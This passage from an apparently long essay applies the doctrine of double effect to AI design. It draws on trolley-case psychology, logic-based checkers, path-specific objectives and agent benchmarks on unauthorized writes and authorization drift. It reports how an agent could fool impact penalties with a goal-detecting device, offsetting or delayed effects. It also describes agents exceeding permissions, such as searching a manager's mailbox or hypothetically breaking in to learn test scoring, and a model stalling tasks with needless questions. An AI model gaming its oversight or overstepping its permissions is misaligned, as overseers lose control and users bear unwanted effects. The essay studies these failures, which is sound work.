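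McMahan (2009) says in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that many moral beliefs seem to presuppose that intention can affect permissibility, and that these beliefs have been fairly stable over time and across cultures. He adds that most moral philosophers agreed, until about forty years before he wrote, that this idea best explained them. That is some evidence for double effect, but Scanlon's hospital and bombing cases are meant to show that the same beliefs could have another explanation.

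Wołk objects that Scanlon's later book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008), criticizes an absolutist version of the doctrine in which permissibility depends solely on intention. Few defenders hold that view, since the doctrine also requires proportionality. This objection limits the scope of Scanlon's criticism, but it doesn't answer Thomson's. Her two doctors give the same drug to the same patient with the same result, so if intention counts at all, it could still make one doctor's act permissible and the other's impermissible.

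The prime minister may also have a good reason to ask about the commander's aims, because a commander who needs civilian deaths will, like Bratman's Terror Bomber, plan how to bring them about. Scanlon could reply that the prime minister is then using the intention as evidence of what the commander will do next. Such evidence is reason enough for someone designing an AI to care about intention. An AI that needs a body on the track will look for someone else if the man on the bridge walks away, and at β = 100 it will score 20 again for doing so. An AI that turns the trolley has no such reason to look for a victim if the side track is empty.

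A designer might also want to avoid building the kind of agent that uses people, even if its acts are no worse. But Scanlon notes that Bennett doubted whether the distinction matters even to an agent's character, since it isn't obvious that someone who adopts a harm as a means is worse than someone willing to accept the same harm as a byproduct. Thomson's malicious doctor is a bad person because of the doctor's ultimate end, but neither railway plan requires an AI that wants anyone dead for its own sake.

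This disagreement reflects two views of agency, which Gould presents in the words of the philosopher Antony Duff. On a utilitarian view like Sidgwick's, people are responsible for every effect they can foresee and control. Defenders of double effect care both whether an event happens and how a person is related to it. An impact penalty is closer to the utilitarian view. Gould accepts the distinction but thinks that double effect allows too much, and insists that people remain responsible for harms they permissibly cause and may owe reparation for them. The penalty partly reflects this, because the AI loses 30 units for the worker's death even if turning the trolley was right. But the deduction affects only the AI's choices and does not compensate the worker's family.

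### How much people care about the difference

Both sides appeal to intuitions about such cases, and psychologists have measured how strong those intuitions are. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. Each study compared how people judged causing a bad outcome as a means with how they judged causing one as a byproduct. Some outcomes were much milder than death. In one case, bleach is spreading toward five rare books, and someone can either divert it onto a single book or use another person's book as a barrier.

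People judged harmful means more severely than harmful side effects, but the difference was much larger when the means involved physical contact, such as pushing someone off a bridge. The table gives the average gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary.

| Who rated the cases | Means involved contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Different people rated each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
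| The same people rated both | 0.71 | 0.24 |

If ratings follow a bell curve and the gap is 0.99, a random rating of a byproduct case is more favorable than a random rating of a means case about 76% of the time. With a gap of 0.41, the figure is about 61%, and with no gap it would be 50%. The 0.41 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.80.

The trolley cases show why contact matters. In one typical comparison, 85% of people accepted turning the trolley onto a side track, but only 12% accepted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. These cases differ both in contact and in whether the plan uses the victim. Researchers can isolate the effect of using the victim by comparing Loop with a version in which a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway. Hauser and colleagues found in 2007 that 56% accepted turning the trolley in Loop and 72% in the boulder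 version. Two later studies found no difference between the versions, with acceptance of each at 89% in one study and 77% in the other.

The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that people have an alarm reaction to typical acts of violence, which combine contact with using the victim. If so, the intuitions offer little support for double effect, which doesn't mention contact. Feltz and May think this is too skeptical, because a small difference remains without contact. Contact might help people notice that the agent is using someone. Or perhaps the gap varies between people. If half of them had a gap of 1 and the other half had none, the average would be 0.5, close to what the studies found. The combined data can't show which of these explanations is right.

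Consent also seems to matter more in some cases than whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Feltz and May describe experiments on euthanasia in which participants did not distinguish between a death that a doctor causes as a means and one that the doctor only foresees. The participants' answers depended mainly on whether the patient had asked to die.

Bago, Aczel and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries. In every group of countries, people were less willing to accept the sacrifice when it involved personal force. In Western countries, force also had a greater effect when the victim was used as a means, as Greene had found, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive.

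Opening a trapdoor by remote control involves no physical contact, and neither does any action an AI takes purely through software. A system trained on ordinary people's judgments of such cases might learn a strong aversion to pushing people but only a weak one to using them as a means.

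## Can an AI be built to refuse harmful means?

To make an AI as unwilling to open a trapdoor under someone as to push them, designers would have to build in the distinction between harming people as a means and harming them as a byproduct. Some researchers have written programs that check an action against the conditions of double effect. Others have changed the reward so that an agent gains nothing by using a protected part of the world. Turner's intent verification also examines what an action is for, but he designed it to stop agents from dodging an impact penalty.

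### Checking an action by logic

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a formal logic so that a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stated premises, can apply it. Its four main conditions are close to Mangan's, but it makes proportionality numerical by requiring the good effects to outweigh the bad ones by more than a threshold, γ.

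They also propose a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform the action. The program does not check this condition because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances is computationally hard.

To check that no harm is a means to the good effect, the program needs a definition of "means", and theirs works by deleting things from the world. Let Γ be the set of statements that describe the situation, f a harm, and g a good effect that comes later. The harm is a means to the good effect if both occur and

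Γ, without the statements that mention anything involved in f ⊢ not g

where ⊢ means that the statements on the left prove the one on the right. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this test is far from perfect, and that it stops making intuitive sense when the two effects involve the same object. Cajetan's physician, whose potion cures the patient but causes weakness, shows how serious this is. Deleting the patient also deletes the recovery, so the weakness wrongly counts as a means to it.

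Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the program on two cases in which a trolley is heading toward two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to a track where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing the third person in front of it. Each death has a value of −1 and γ is 0.5, so an action that saves two people and kills one is good enough. Deleting the third person doesn't affect the rescue in the first case, but in the second it leaves nothing to stop the trolley. The program therefore permits the switch and rejects the push. The prover took less than half a second to check for harmful means in each case.

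The researchers supplied almost everything else by hand, including the layout of the tracks, where everyone stood, the value of a life and an obligation to save the two people. The program then inferred that an agent that believed it ought to save the two people intended to save them. The condition on intention therefore could not catch a bad motive, because the model contained only the motive the researchers had put there. The simulations are good evidence that a computer can apply the conditions, but the program didn't have to discover what an agent was aiming at.

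That condition also didn't distinguish the two cases, which differ only in whether the harm is a means. In Thomson's Loop case, the man's death counts as a means under the deletion test, so the program would forbid turning the trolley. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect permits such acts if the agent doesn't explicitly intend the harm. A designer could imitate this doctrine by dropping the condition on means, but the program would then permit the push as well.

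Others had formalized double effect before Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who call Bentzen's 2016 version an important first step but note that it has no implementation. Berreby and colleagues, and separately Pereira and Saptawijaya, had written working programs in simpler logics. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that such logics can produce contradictions when they deal with knowledge or intention. For example, a detective may know that the owner of the knife is the killer without knowing that Moe owns it. A simple logic lets one replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The same problem arises with intentions, since someone may intend to hit a target under one description but not another.

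They also want to use their program to check AI systems that work differently, which would require those systems to reveal what they intend and what they regard as forbidden. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car's action passes the check. A checker that saw only the cars' behavior and options couldn't tell them apart. Asking a car what it intends would work only if it answered honestly.

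They add that nobody can infer intentions from a utility function, because people value winning a million dollars without intending to win it. That is true of utility alone, but Ward and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by also using the agent's beliefs and its other options. Intentions are easier to identify in a planner that works toward an explicit goal by listing the conditions and results of each step. An effect then counts as a means to another if one step in the plan requires the first effect and a later step produces the second. The 2017 program could not handle uncertainty, though, and it is rarely certain that a real plan will kill exactly one person.

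The same group later applied the doctrine to guns in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), which simulates an AI that locks a gun when a would-be killer tries to use it. In a second simulation, the AI lets someone shoot the attacker, because it can prove that double effect permits killing one attacker to save four police officers. The AI needs information about what the person holding the gun intends, which is harder to get than information about its own plan.

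Under the deletion test, the attacker's death could be a byproduct because the officers would be safe if the attacker were absent. This result fits the view of Aquinas's followers. But the test only identifies victims whose presence helps the plan, so it also treats the death of any innocent person who is in the way as a byproduct. In the craniotomy case, deleting the fetus leaves the woman safe, so the test classes its death as a byproduct, although Quinn counted the operation as direct agency.

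### Taking away the reward for using people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route.

In this small world, the designers could subtract 11 for barging, and the agent would take the long way. The method is meant for things that are much harder to score, such as a user's tastes or political beliefs. Nobody could write down the right penalty for every change in someone's politics, and it may be wrong for a designer to rank political beliefs at all. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They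 want the agent to have no incentive to control the delicate part in any direction.

To achieve this, they change the calculation of the reward. The designers choose a default action, such as doing nothing, and estimate how the delicate part, Z, would turn out under it. For each action a that the agent considers, they then calculate

score(a) = expected reward from a, with Z as the default action would leave it

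and train the agent to maximize this score. In the ice cream world, Z is the person's position, and by default the person stays on the path. The calculation therefore treats the short way as blocked even after the agent has barged the person into the river. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, the long way scores 1, and the agent takes the long way.

A "path-specific objective" is named for the causal paths from an agent's action to its reward. The new score leaves out every path that runs through Z, so Farquhar and colleagues can prove that the incentive is gone. They say the resulting agent doesn't intend to affect the delicate part, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense of intention.

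The agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, their default position is now in the river, and the agent takes the short way. In one test, the agent made a random move a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barged the person by accident and then walked on to the ice cream. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. It is compatible with double effect, since the agent never aimed at the harm. But the agent has no reason to pull the person out, because it can't improve its score by changing where they are.

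In the railway example, an impact penalty with β = 100 gave the same score to turning the trolley and dropping the man. For the path-specific score, suppose the delicate part is each person's position and condition. The calculation then leaves the man on the bridge, so nothing stops the trolley and the plan to drop him earns 0. Turning the trolley does not depend on the worker on the side track, so that plan keeps its full reward of 50. The last row of the table adds a third plan, which kills the same worker to save a crate worth 2.

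| Plan | Reward | d | Score with impact penalty | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley onto one worker to save five | 50 | 0.3 | 20 | 50 |
| Drop the man to save five | 50 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 |
| Turn the trolley onto one worker to save a crate | 2 | 0.3 | −28 | 2 |

The path-specific score separates the first two plans, which the impact penalty can't do because it doesn't take into account whether a harm is useful to the plan. But the path-specific score would let the AI kill a worker for the sake of a crate, because doing nothing scores 0 and the worker's death, as a byproduct, doesn't lower the plan's score. The impact penalty easily prevents this because it counts harm done as a byproduct.

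Farquhar and colleagues found the second gap in their own experiment, which simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommender receives a reward of 1 per click, and users grow more interested in whatever they see. Copies of the best recommenders periodically replace the worst, which favors those that make their users predictable. When the researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and chose the best recommenders by path-specific scores, preferences drifted more slowly than under the ordinary method, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeatedly showing people the same topics.

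The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do it much harm. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides and can think for themselves. But if the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones most likely to radicalize them, a recommender that optimizes only for clicks will reliably radicalize the user as a side effect. The user is then in the same position as the civilians near the tactical bomber's factory, and a path-specific objective has no proportionality condition to protect the user. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove, and that several earlier methods depended on it without acknowledging this.

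One remedy is to subtract the impact penalty from the path-specific score. The three railway plans would then score 20, −30 and −28, so the AI would carry out only the first, as double effect recommends. It would also refuse to drop the man however much reward was at stake, since the reward for that plan would always be 0. This works well for harms to people's bodies, but it partly defeats the purpose for beliefs, because an AI penalized for every change in a user's opinions may have a reason to keep the user from changing their mind.

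### Penalizing steps that don't serve the goal

Turner's intent verification addresses a problem that an impact penalty creates. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could pursue many other goals. A clever agent might find ways to keep those measurements steady while changing the world a great deal. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several such workarounds that readers had pointed out.

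In the most striking trick, the agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent could score 0.4 on each of the other goals before seizing control of a factory and 0.9 afterward. That change should produce a large penalty. But if the device holds the score to 0.4 whenever the agent pursues one of the other goals, the measured change is zero, and the agent can use the whole factory for its real goal. Other tricks include arranging in advance for later effects to cancel out, hiding a plan so that people don't react to it, and delaying the impact until measurement ends.

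Each of these tricks seems to involve a step that doesn't help with the agent's real goal, such as building the device, which makes no paperclips. Intent verification gives every such step a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any plan can gain. For agents that act in large steps, Turner suggested allowing the agent only to do nothing or to take the step that is best for the goal. The agent would then follow its best plan until the ordinary penalty stopped it.

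Readers of the proposal doubted that the check could separate tricks from honest restraint. One pointed out that a low-impact plan also contains steps that hold the agent back. Suppose an agent orders one paperclip, and a machine asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. If the agent answers "yes", it gets fewer paperclips than it could have. Turner replied that the check compares the outcome with doing nothing, not with the best possible plan. This reply seems to work here, because an agent that never answers presumably gets no paperclip.

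Another reader's objection is harder to answer. The check estimates how well the agent could do after each step if it pursued its goal without restraint. For many goals, an unrestrained agent would start by seizing power. Suppose a paperclip takes five steps to make. The first step helps only if the agent takes the other four, but an unrestrained agent would drop the work and seek power. The first step therefore fails the check, while a step toward seizing power passes. Turner accepted that the check would reject some harmless steps, and argued that loosening it should be easier than stopping malicious behavior had been. A third reader replied that a rule can stop all bad behavior by forbidding everything, and the whole difficulty is then in loosening it. That seems right, and Turner didn't give a looser version that solved the problem.

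The same reader asked about an agent that knows exactly how its world works and could carry out its plan equally well later. Starting now wouldn't improve its prospects, so it would wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed but expected such situations to be uncommon.

Even a perfect version of the check would allow any harm that helps the plan, such as opening the trapdoor. It would reject warning the worker on the side track, because that doesn't help to save the five, so it would discourage the precaution that Walzer expects of soldiers. In response to a related example, about a coffee robot that avoids crushing a baby, Turner said that people might shut the robot off if it crushed the baby. By that reasoning, the check could also allow a warning, but only if the AI expected people to find out that it hadn't given one.

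Turner seems to have dropped the check fairly soon. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a follow-up from December 2018, presents a simplified version of the method and doesn't mention the check. Turner and colleagues also leave it out of their 2019 paper, which relies on the step-by-step baseline to prevent offsetting.

In 2020 Turner tried to close the loophole by shifting the penalty from changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals to gains in its ability to pursue its own goal in the future. A device that kept this ability low would also keep the agent from using it, so the factory trick would gain nothing. This almost reverses intent verification, which had required each step to make the agent's goal more attainable. The agent could still build a helper that held it back whenever it was about to incur a penalty. A commenter also complained that the new version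 couldn't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, since breaking a vase doesn't make an agent better at making paperclips.

### A penalty with two weights

A designer who wants to discourage harmful means without forbidding them could charge more for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI pays 100 units of reward per unit of deviation for byproducts and 200 for harmful means:

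total reward = r − 100 · d(byproducts) − 200 · d(harmful means)

With a reward of 50 and a deviation of 0.3, the two ways of saving the five workers no longer tie:

side track: 50 − 100 × 0.3 = 20

trapdoor: 50 − 200 × 0.3 = −10

The AI turns the trolley. If there were no side track, it would do nothing and let the five die, since that scores 0. This resembles the secular version of double effect, because a large enough reward (here, anything above 60) can still justify a harmful means.

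The ratio of the weights also determines when the AI prefers using one person to harming several as a byproduct. If the reward is 80 and several workers on the side track raise its deviation to 0.9, turning the trolley scores −10 and dropping the man scores 20, so the AI drops him. It will prefer the trapdoor whenever the side track involves more than twice as much deviation as the trapdoor does. The factor of two doesn't come from the doctrine of double effect, and examining the formula can't settle whether it should be ten or whether no number is high enough.

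To use this penalty, the designer needs a way to tell which harms are means. The path-specific calculation could serve as a test. A simulator would recalculate the plan's reward with the victim left as they would have been by default, and the higher weight would apply if the reward fell. But nobody can observe a world in which the trapdoor opened and the man stayed on the bridge. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't measure such effects beyond a single step, so the result depends on the simulator's assumptions. The test also wouldn't work for a system whose plans nobody can read. And it gives the agent a new reason to cheat, since getting the man's death reclassified as a byproduct would reduce its penalty by 30 units.

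The designer also needs a list of protected things. Breaking eggs is a means to an omelette, so at the higher weight the omelette scores 50 − 200 × 0.3 = −10, and the kitchen robot stops cooking. The higher weight should therefore apply only to things the robot may not use, such as people's bodies or perhaps eggs set aside for someone's birthday cake. Even "people's bodies" is too broad, because a surgical robot that amputates a leg to save the patient would also score −10. The list therefore needs an exception for patients who have agreed to an operation. Farquhar and colleagues face the same choice about what to treat as delicate, and call it a complicated ethical decision.

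The closeness problem reappears in how the designer describes what is protected. If the list protects only whether the man is alive, the simulator models him alive on the track, where his body would stop the trolley just as well. The reward doesn't fall, so his death counts as a byproduct and the trapdoor scores 20 again. The terror bomber's excuse uses the same reasoning. To block it, the designer has to protect the man's position too, which brings the calculation closer to Quinn's test.

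If a pure path-specific objective protects the person's position, the agent in the ice cream world would gain nothing by politely asking them to step aside, because the calculation would still treat them as blocking the path. The two-weight penalty handles this case better because it penalizes harm, and stepping aside causes hardly any.

It still has trouble with victims who are in the way, such as Sam, whom Jack sends to his death to be alone with Mary. If the simulator leaves Sam in the library, Jack's plan fails, so Sam's death counts as a harmful means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test instead deletes Sam from the world. Jack then gets what he wants, so the death counts as a byproduct. With a deviation of 0.3, an AI in Jack's place would be penalized 60 units on the first test and 30 on the second.

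## How are permitted and collateral effects separated in today's AI agents?

A penalty that gives extra weight to harmful means needs a simulator and a list of protected things. An AI agent that answers email and moves meetings usually has neither. It is a language model that can call functions, known as tools, to send a message, cancel an event or delete a file, and each call leaves a log entry. Researchers who test such agents therefore tend to ask whether the user permitted each change, rather than how large it was or what it was for.

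### Writes minus permissions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For every task, the researchers specified which changes the user's request authorizes. A program then goes through the agent's log, collects every call that successfully changed something (a "write"), and computes

collateral damage = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

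W is the set of writes the agent made, A_explicit is the set the user authorized, and the backslash means the program removes the second set from the first. A_implicit covers only one bookkeeping step, marking an email as read while answering or filing it.

In one task, a user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same problem. Removing the authorized reply from the agent's effects leaves the comment, which counts as collateral damage even if a colleague would have found it useful.

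Authorizing writes in this way is narrower than TurnTrout's whitelist, which exempted a whole kind of change, such as turning any egg in the building into an omelette. Permission to send one reply covers only that reply. The formula also has no β, because it lists unauthorized writes without weighing them against the value of the task.

Each model tried each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. The agents met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized write. A benchmark that checked only the goal would have passed the runs with unauthorized writes.

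But 12.8% overstates how often agents finish a job and do something extra. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked before changing anything. These tasks had no goal to check, so the program counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. In 192 of the 252 runs counted as meeting the goal and causing damage, the agent had acted on an ambiguous request without asking. On the 156 tasks with a clear request, 4.1% of successful runs (60 of 1,477) included an unauthorized write.

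The rate of collateral damage ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Skill at office work evidently doesn't determine how careful a model is, since DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek caused damage in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. These rates describe an earlier generation of models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date GPT-5.4 to March 2026 and list a newer flagship in July.

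### When the user hasn't said enough

A typical ambiguous request is to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agents had instructions to ask a short question in such cases instead of guessing, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs they changed something without asking first. They did so most often (76.1%) when the target belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or a group of linked tickets, and least often (10.6%) when it stood alone.

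When a request is ambiguous, the researchers leave the explicit authorization set empty, so any write counts as a violation. Zhang and colleagues' household robot treated unclear permissions the same way.

People don't always agree about what an agent is permitted to do. Three volunteers judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and their majority view matched the benchmark on 72. In the other six, the majority would have allowed a write that the benchmark forbids, so the benchmark seems to be somewhat stricter than ordinary opinion.

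On 115 of the tasks, including all the ambiguous ones, the researchers also told three models to stop and ask before any write that would reach someone outside the office or change something the user hadn't named.

| Model | Damage, usual instructions | Damage, told to confirm | Goal met, usual instructions | Goal met, told to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
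| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Confirmation cut the damage by at least half but left more tasks unfinished, much as raising β makes a gridworld agent safer but less useful. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most careful model in the main test, but on 17.3% of clear requests it asked an unnecessary question and left the task undone, more often than any other model.

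By design, SABENCH measures noncompliance rather than harm. A program can check a log against a list of permitted writes without anyone interpreting the agent's words, and another team can repeat the check exactly. Judging the harm from a write would require an opinion about its consequences. The program also records whether an unauthorized write was visible outside the office, which happened in 7.6% of all runs. Otherwise, it counts all unauthorized writes equally, whether a stray comment on a ticket or a confidential plan sent to the wrong customer.

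This makes the measure a poor fit for double effect, which applies only to harms, whereas many of the unauthorized writes hurt nobody. Conversely, if a user authorizes a threatening email to a debtor, the measure does not count the debtor's fear as collateral damage. An impact penalty that exempts whatever the task requires would not count it either.

### Shortcuts that the task doesn't need

An agent could read every message in a company's mailboxes before sending one authorized reply and still get a perfect score on SABENCH, which ignores reading. An impact penalty has the same gap, since it lets a household robot read its owner's diary and put it back. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, count unauthorized reading as well. They describe what an agent may do as a boundary with four parts:

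B = (D, T, S, H)

The agent's boundary consists of the data it may access (D), the tools it may use (T), the scope of the task (S) and how long it may continue (H). The agent drifts if at least one of its actions crosses this boundary in pursuit of the user's goal, without an attacker telling it to.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks. Each is meant to offer a permitted way to do the job and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no permission to take. The temptation comes from the results of permitted steps. For example, a record that the agent is allowed to read may include a detail that makes an unauthorized search seem like the natural next step, though nothing in the record instructs the agent to search. The table shows five of the 13 models tested.

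| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Ministral-3-14B was best at completing tasks within bounds, although several models completed more tasks overall. Llama-4-Maverick hardly drifted, but it did very little overall.

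Most of the drift seems to have been avoidable, because in 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analyzed, at least one run completed the task without drifting. But when a person checked 20 random tasks, the permitted route was workable in only 70% of them, so in some tasks the agent may have had little choice but to drift.

Cao and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test, and these figures don't measure how often agents drift in ordinary use. They kept a task only if agents took one of its shortcuts in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made half of those trial runs, which probably inflates its drift rate, the highest of the 13. The difference from SABENCH is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both teams tested. It caused collateral damage in 12.4% of its SABENCH runs and drifted in 57.1% of its runs on Cao and colleagues' benchmark, which counts more kinds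 of violation and selects tasks in which agents are more likely to take shortcuts.

Collecting more data than the task needed was the most common kind of drift, and it tended to happen in the first half of a run. Agents usually took on extra objectives later. Having the agent write a plan before carrying it out lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that didn't drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. An agent that fails to act can't drift, so a low drift rate is an improvement only if the agent still completes its tasks.

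### Byproducts, extras and means

In Cao and colleagues' opening example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. A drifting agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox for material, as a means to a better email. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends to obtain that material, because it would have no reason to search if it already had the material.

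It is less clear that the agent intends to invade the manager's privacy. Like the terror bomber, it could claim that it intended only to get the text and merely foresaw the intrusion. Under McMahan's version of the doctrine, this excuse fails if the agent believed that reading the mailbox was an intrusion. On Krakovna's definition, the search is a side effect because the task didn't need it, even though it helped the agent.

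The unauthorized writes in SABENCH are more varied. Its tasks contain four kinds of trap, and the last column of the table below shows where a typical failure would fall under double effect. The benchmark doesn't classify failures this way, and would need evidence of the agent's reasons to do so.

| Trap | Typical failure | Rate of damage | Under double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | forwards one of two emails that fit the request | 38.8% | intended, on a guess about the user's wishes |
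| Wrong target | answers a look-alike email | 7.8% | intended under a mistaken description |
| Cascade | moves a meeting and notifies outside partners | 6.5% | byproduct, if the notices follow automatically |
| Overreach | answers a customer and comments on a linked ticket | 11.0% | intended, as an unrequested extra |

Only the cascade clearly resembles the civilian deaths in the tactical bomber case. An agent that comments on a ticket does so on purpose, so the comment isn't a byproduct. It isn't a means to the reply either, because the reply would have gone just as well without it. The comment seems to be a second aim, perhaps to help in a way nobody requested. An experimenter could test this by putting an identical comment on the ticket beforehand. If the agent then added nothing, that would be some evidence that it had been aiming to get the comment onto the ticket.

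An agent may also cause serious harm as a means to its goal. For example, an agent taking a test might break into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. A list of permitted actions would rule out the break-in without anyone having to know the agent's motive.

### Drawing the boundary in advance

In SABENCH and the drift benchmark, the permissions come with the task. A real user just makes a request, so somebody has to work out what it authorizes. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, have a language model translate the request into a contract before the agent reads anything from outside. The contract states which kinds of change are allowed, to what, and how many times. (They use "task effect" for any lasting or consequential change that a tool call makes outside the agent, whether or not the user wants it.)

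Some details of the contract can only be filled in while the agent is working. If a user asks it to send a report to the project's owner, the agent has to look up who that is. What it finds can supply the missing detail but can't permit anything more, so a document that tells the agent to send the report to a second address has no effect. Liao and colleagues designed the system to defend against attackers who plant such instructions. The contract should also stop the agent from posting an unprompted comment on a ticket, provided the user's request was translated into the contract correctly.

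Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label the tools instead, and they cite the work of Krakovna and her colleagues on side effects as a forerunner. Each tool has one of four labels:

- pure, if it only computes something
- read, if it looks at the state of the world without changing it
- write, if it makes a change that someone can correct later
- destructive, if it makes a change that nobody can take back

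Before taking a destructive action, an agent has to propose it and wait for the user to confirm. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. The label therefore reflects a human judgment about consequences, which a measure of the amount of change alone would miss.

In one of Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, an untrained model with about 4 billion parameters made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation. Training taught such models to follow the confirmation rule for familiar tools, but the habit carried over only partly to an online shop with tools they hadn't seen. The researchers found that a model that never sees the labels connects the habit with particular tool names. This is a small-scale version of the worry that an agent given a whitelist may learn the examples without learning what they have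 in common.

### What the developers' rules resemble

OpenAI publishes a document describing how its models should behave. In September 2025, as it released agents that could act in the world, OpenAI added two rules about the scope of the agents' work and its side effects. Its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention any change to these rules. The document states aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet them.

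OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer actions that it can easily undo. This guidance closely resembles an impact penalty based on reachability. In one example, a user wants help clearing out an inbox, and the assistant proposes archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them. The list of side effects includes buying tickets, which may be what the user asked for, so the term covers changes that the task requires, as an impact measure without exemptions does.

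The exemption comes from what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy. The user and the assistant agree on which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the assistant might propose a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The assistant has to stay within the agreed scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest.

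OpenAI also wants each action to be "proportionate to the established objectives". In context, this means the assistant should tailor its actions narrowly to the objective. The rule is closer to Aquinas's requirement that people defending their own lives use no more force than necessary. It is less like the fourth condition of double effect, though the wording is similar. It doesn't clearly require the assistant to abandon an objective that isn't worth the damage, whereas Walzer's separate test of proportionality would require soldiers to do so.

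Another rule comes closest to restricting harmful means. It forbids hacking, deception, acquiring resources and a few other high-risk activities unless the assistant's instructions explicitly authorize them. An agent would usually do these things to achieve something else, such as lying to obtain a password, but the rule applies whatever role they play in the plan. The permission comes from whoever gives the instructions, so a user can authorize the agent to deceive a third party. In the surgical cases that defenders of double effect accept, the person who is harmed has agreed to it. OpenAI limits what users can authorize through separate commitments that its models should never facilitate such things as violence, terrorism or mass surveillance.

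Another OpenAI rule forbids the assistant to adopt goals of its own, including self-preservation, evading shutdown and gathering resources. It may consider these only when strictly instrumental to following its instructions. Under double effect, a harm isn't excused because it is a means rather than an end. Read alone, OpenAI's exception might even cover Ward and colleagues' coffee robot, which resists being switched off only because it has coffee to make. The scope rules largely address this problem by requiring a shutdown timer, after which the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new scope.

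If two of OpenAI's highest-level rules conflict, the assistant should default to inaction. That is usually sensible for an agent handling email but would be dangerous for one driving a car on a winding road.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a different kind of document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values that the company hopes Claude will have. In its summary, Anthropic says that it wants Claude to use nuanced reasoning in "weighing the values at stake when avoiding harm". This resembles the proportionality condition. It also resembles a scaled penalty, because a large enough good can outweigh a harm, but it leaves the weighing to judgment, which is how Mangan thought people should apply double effect.

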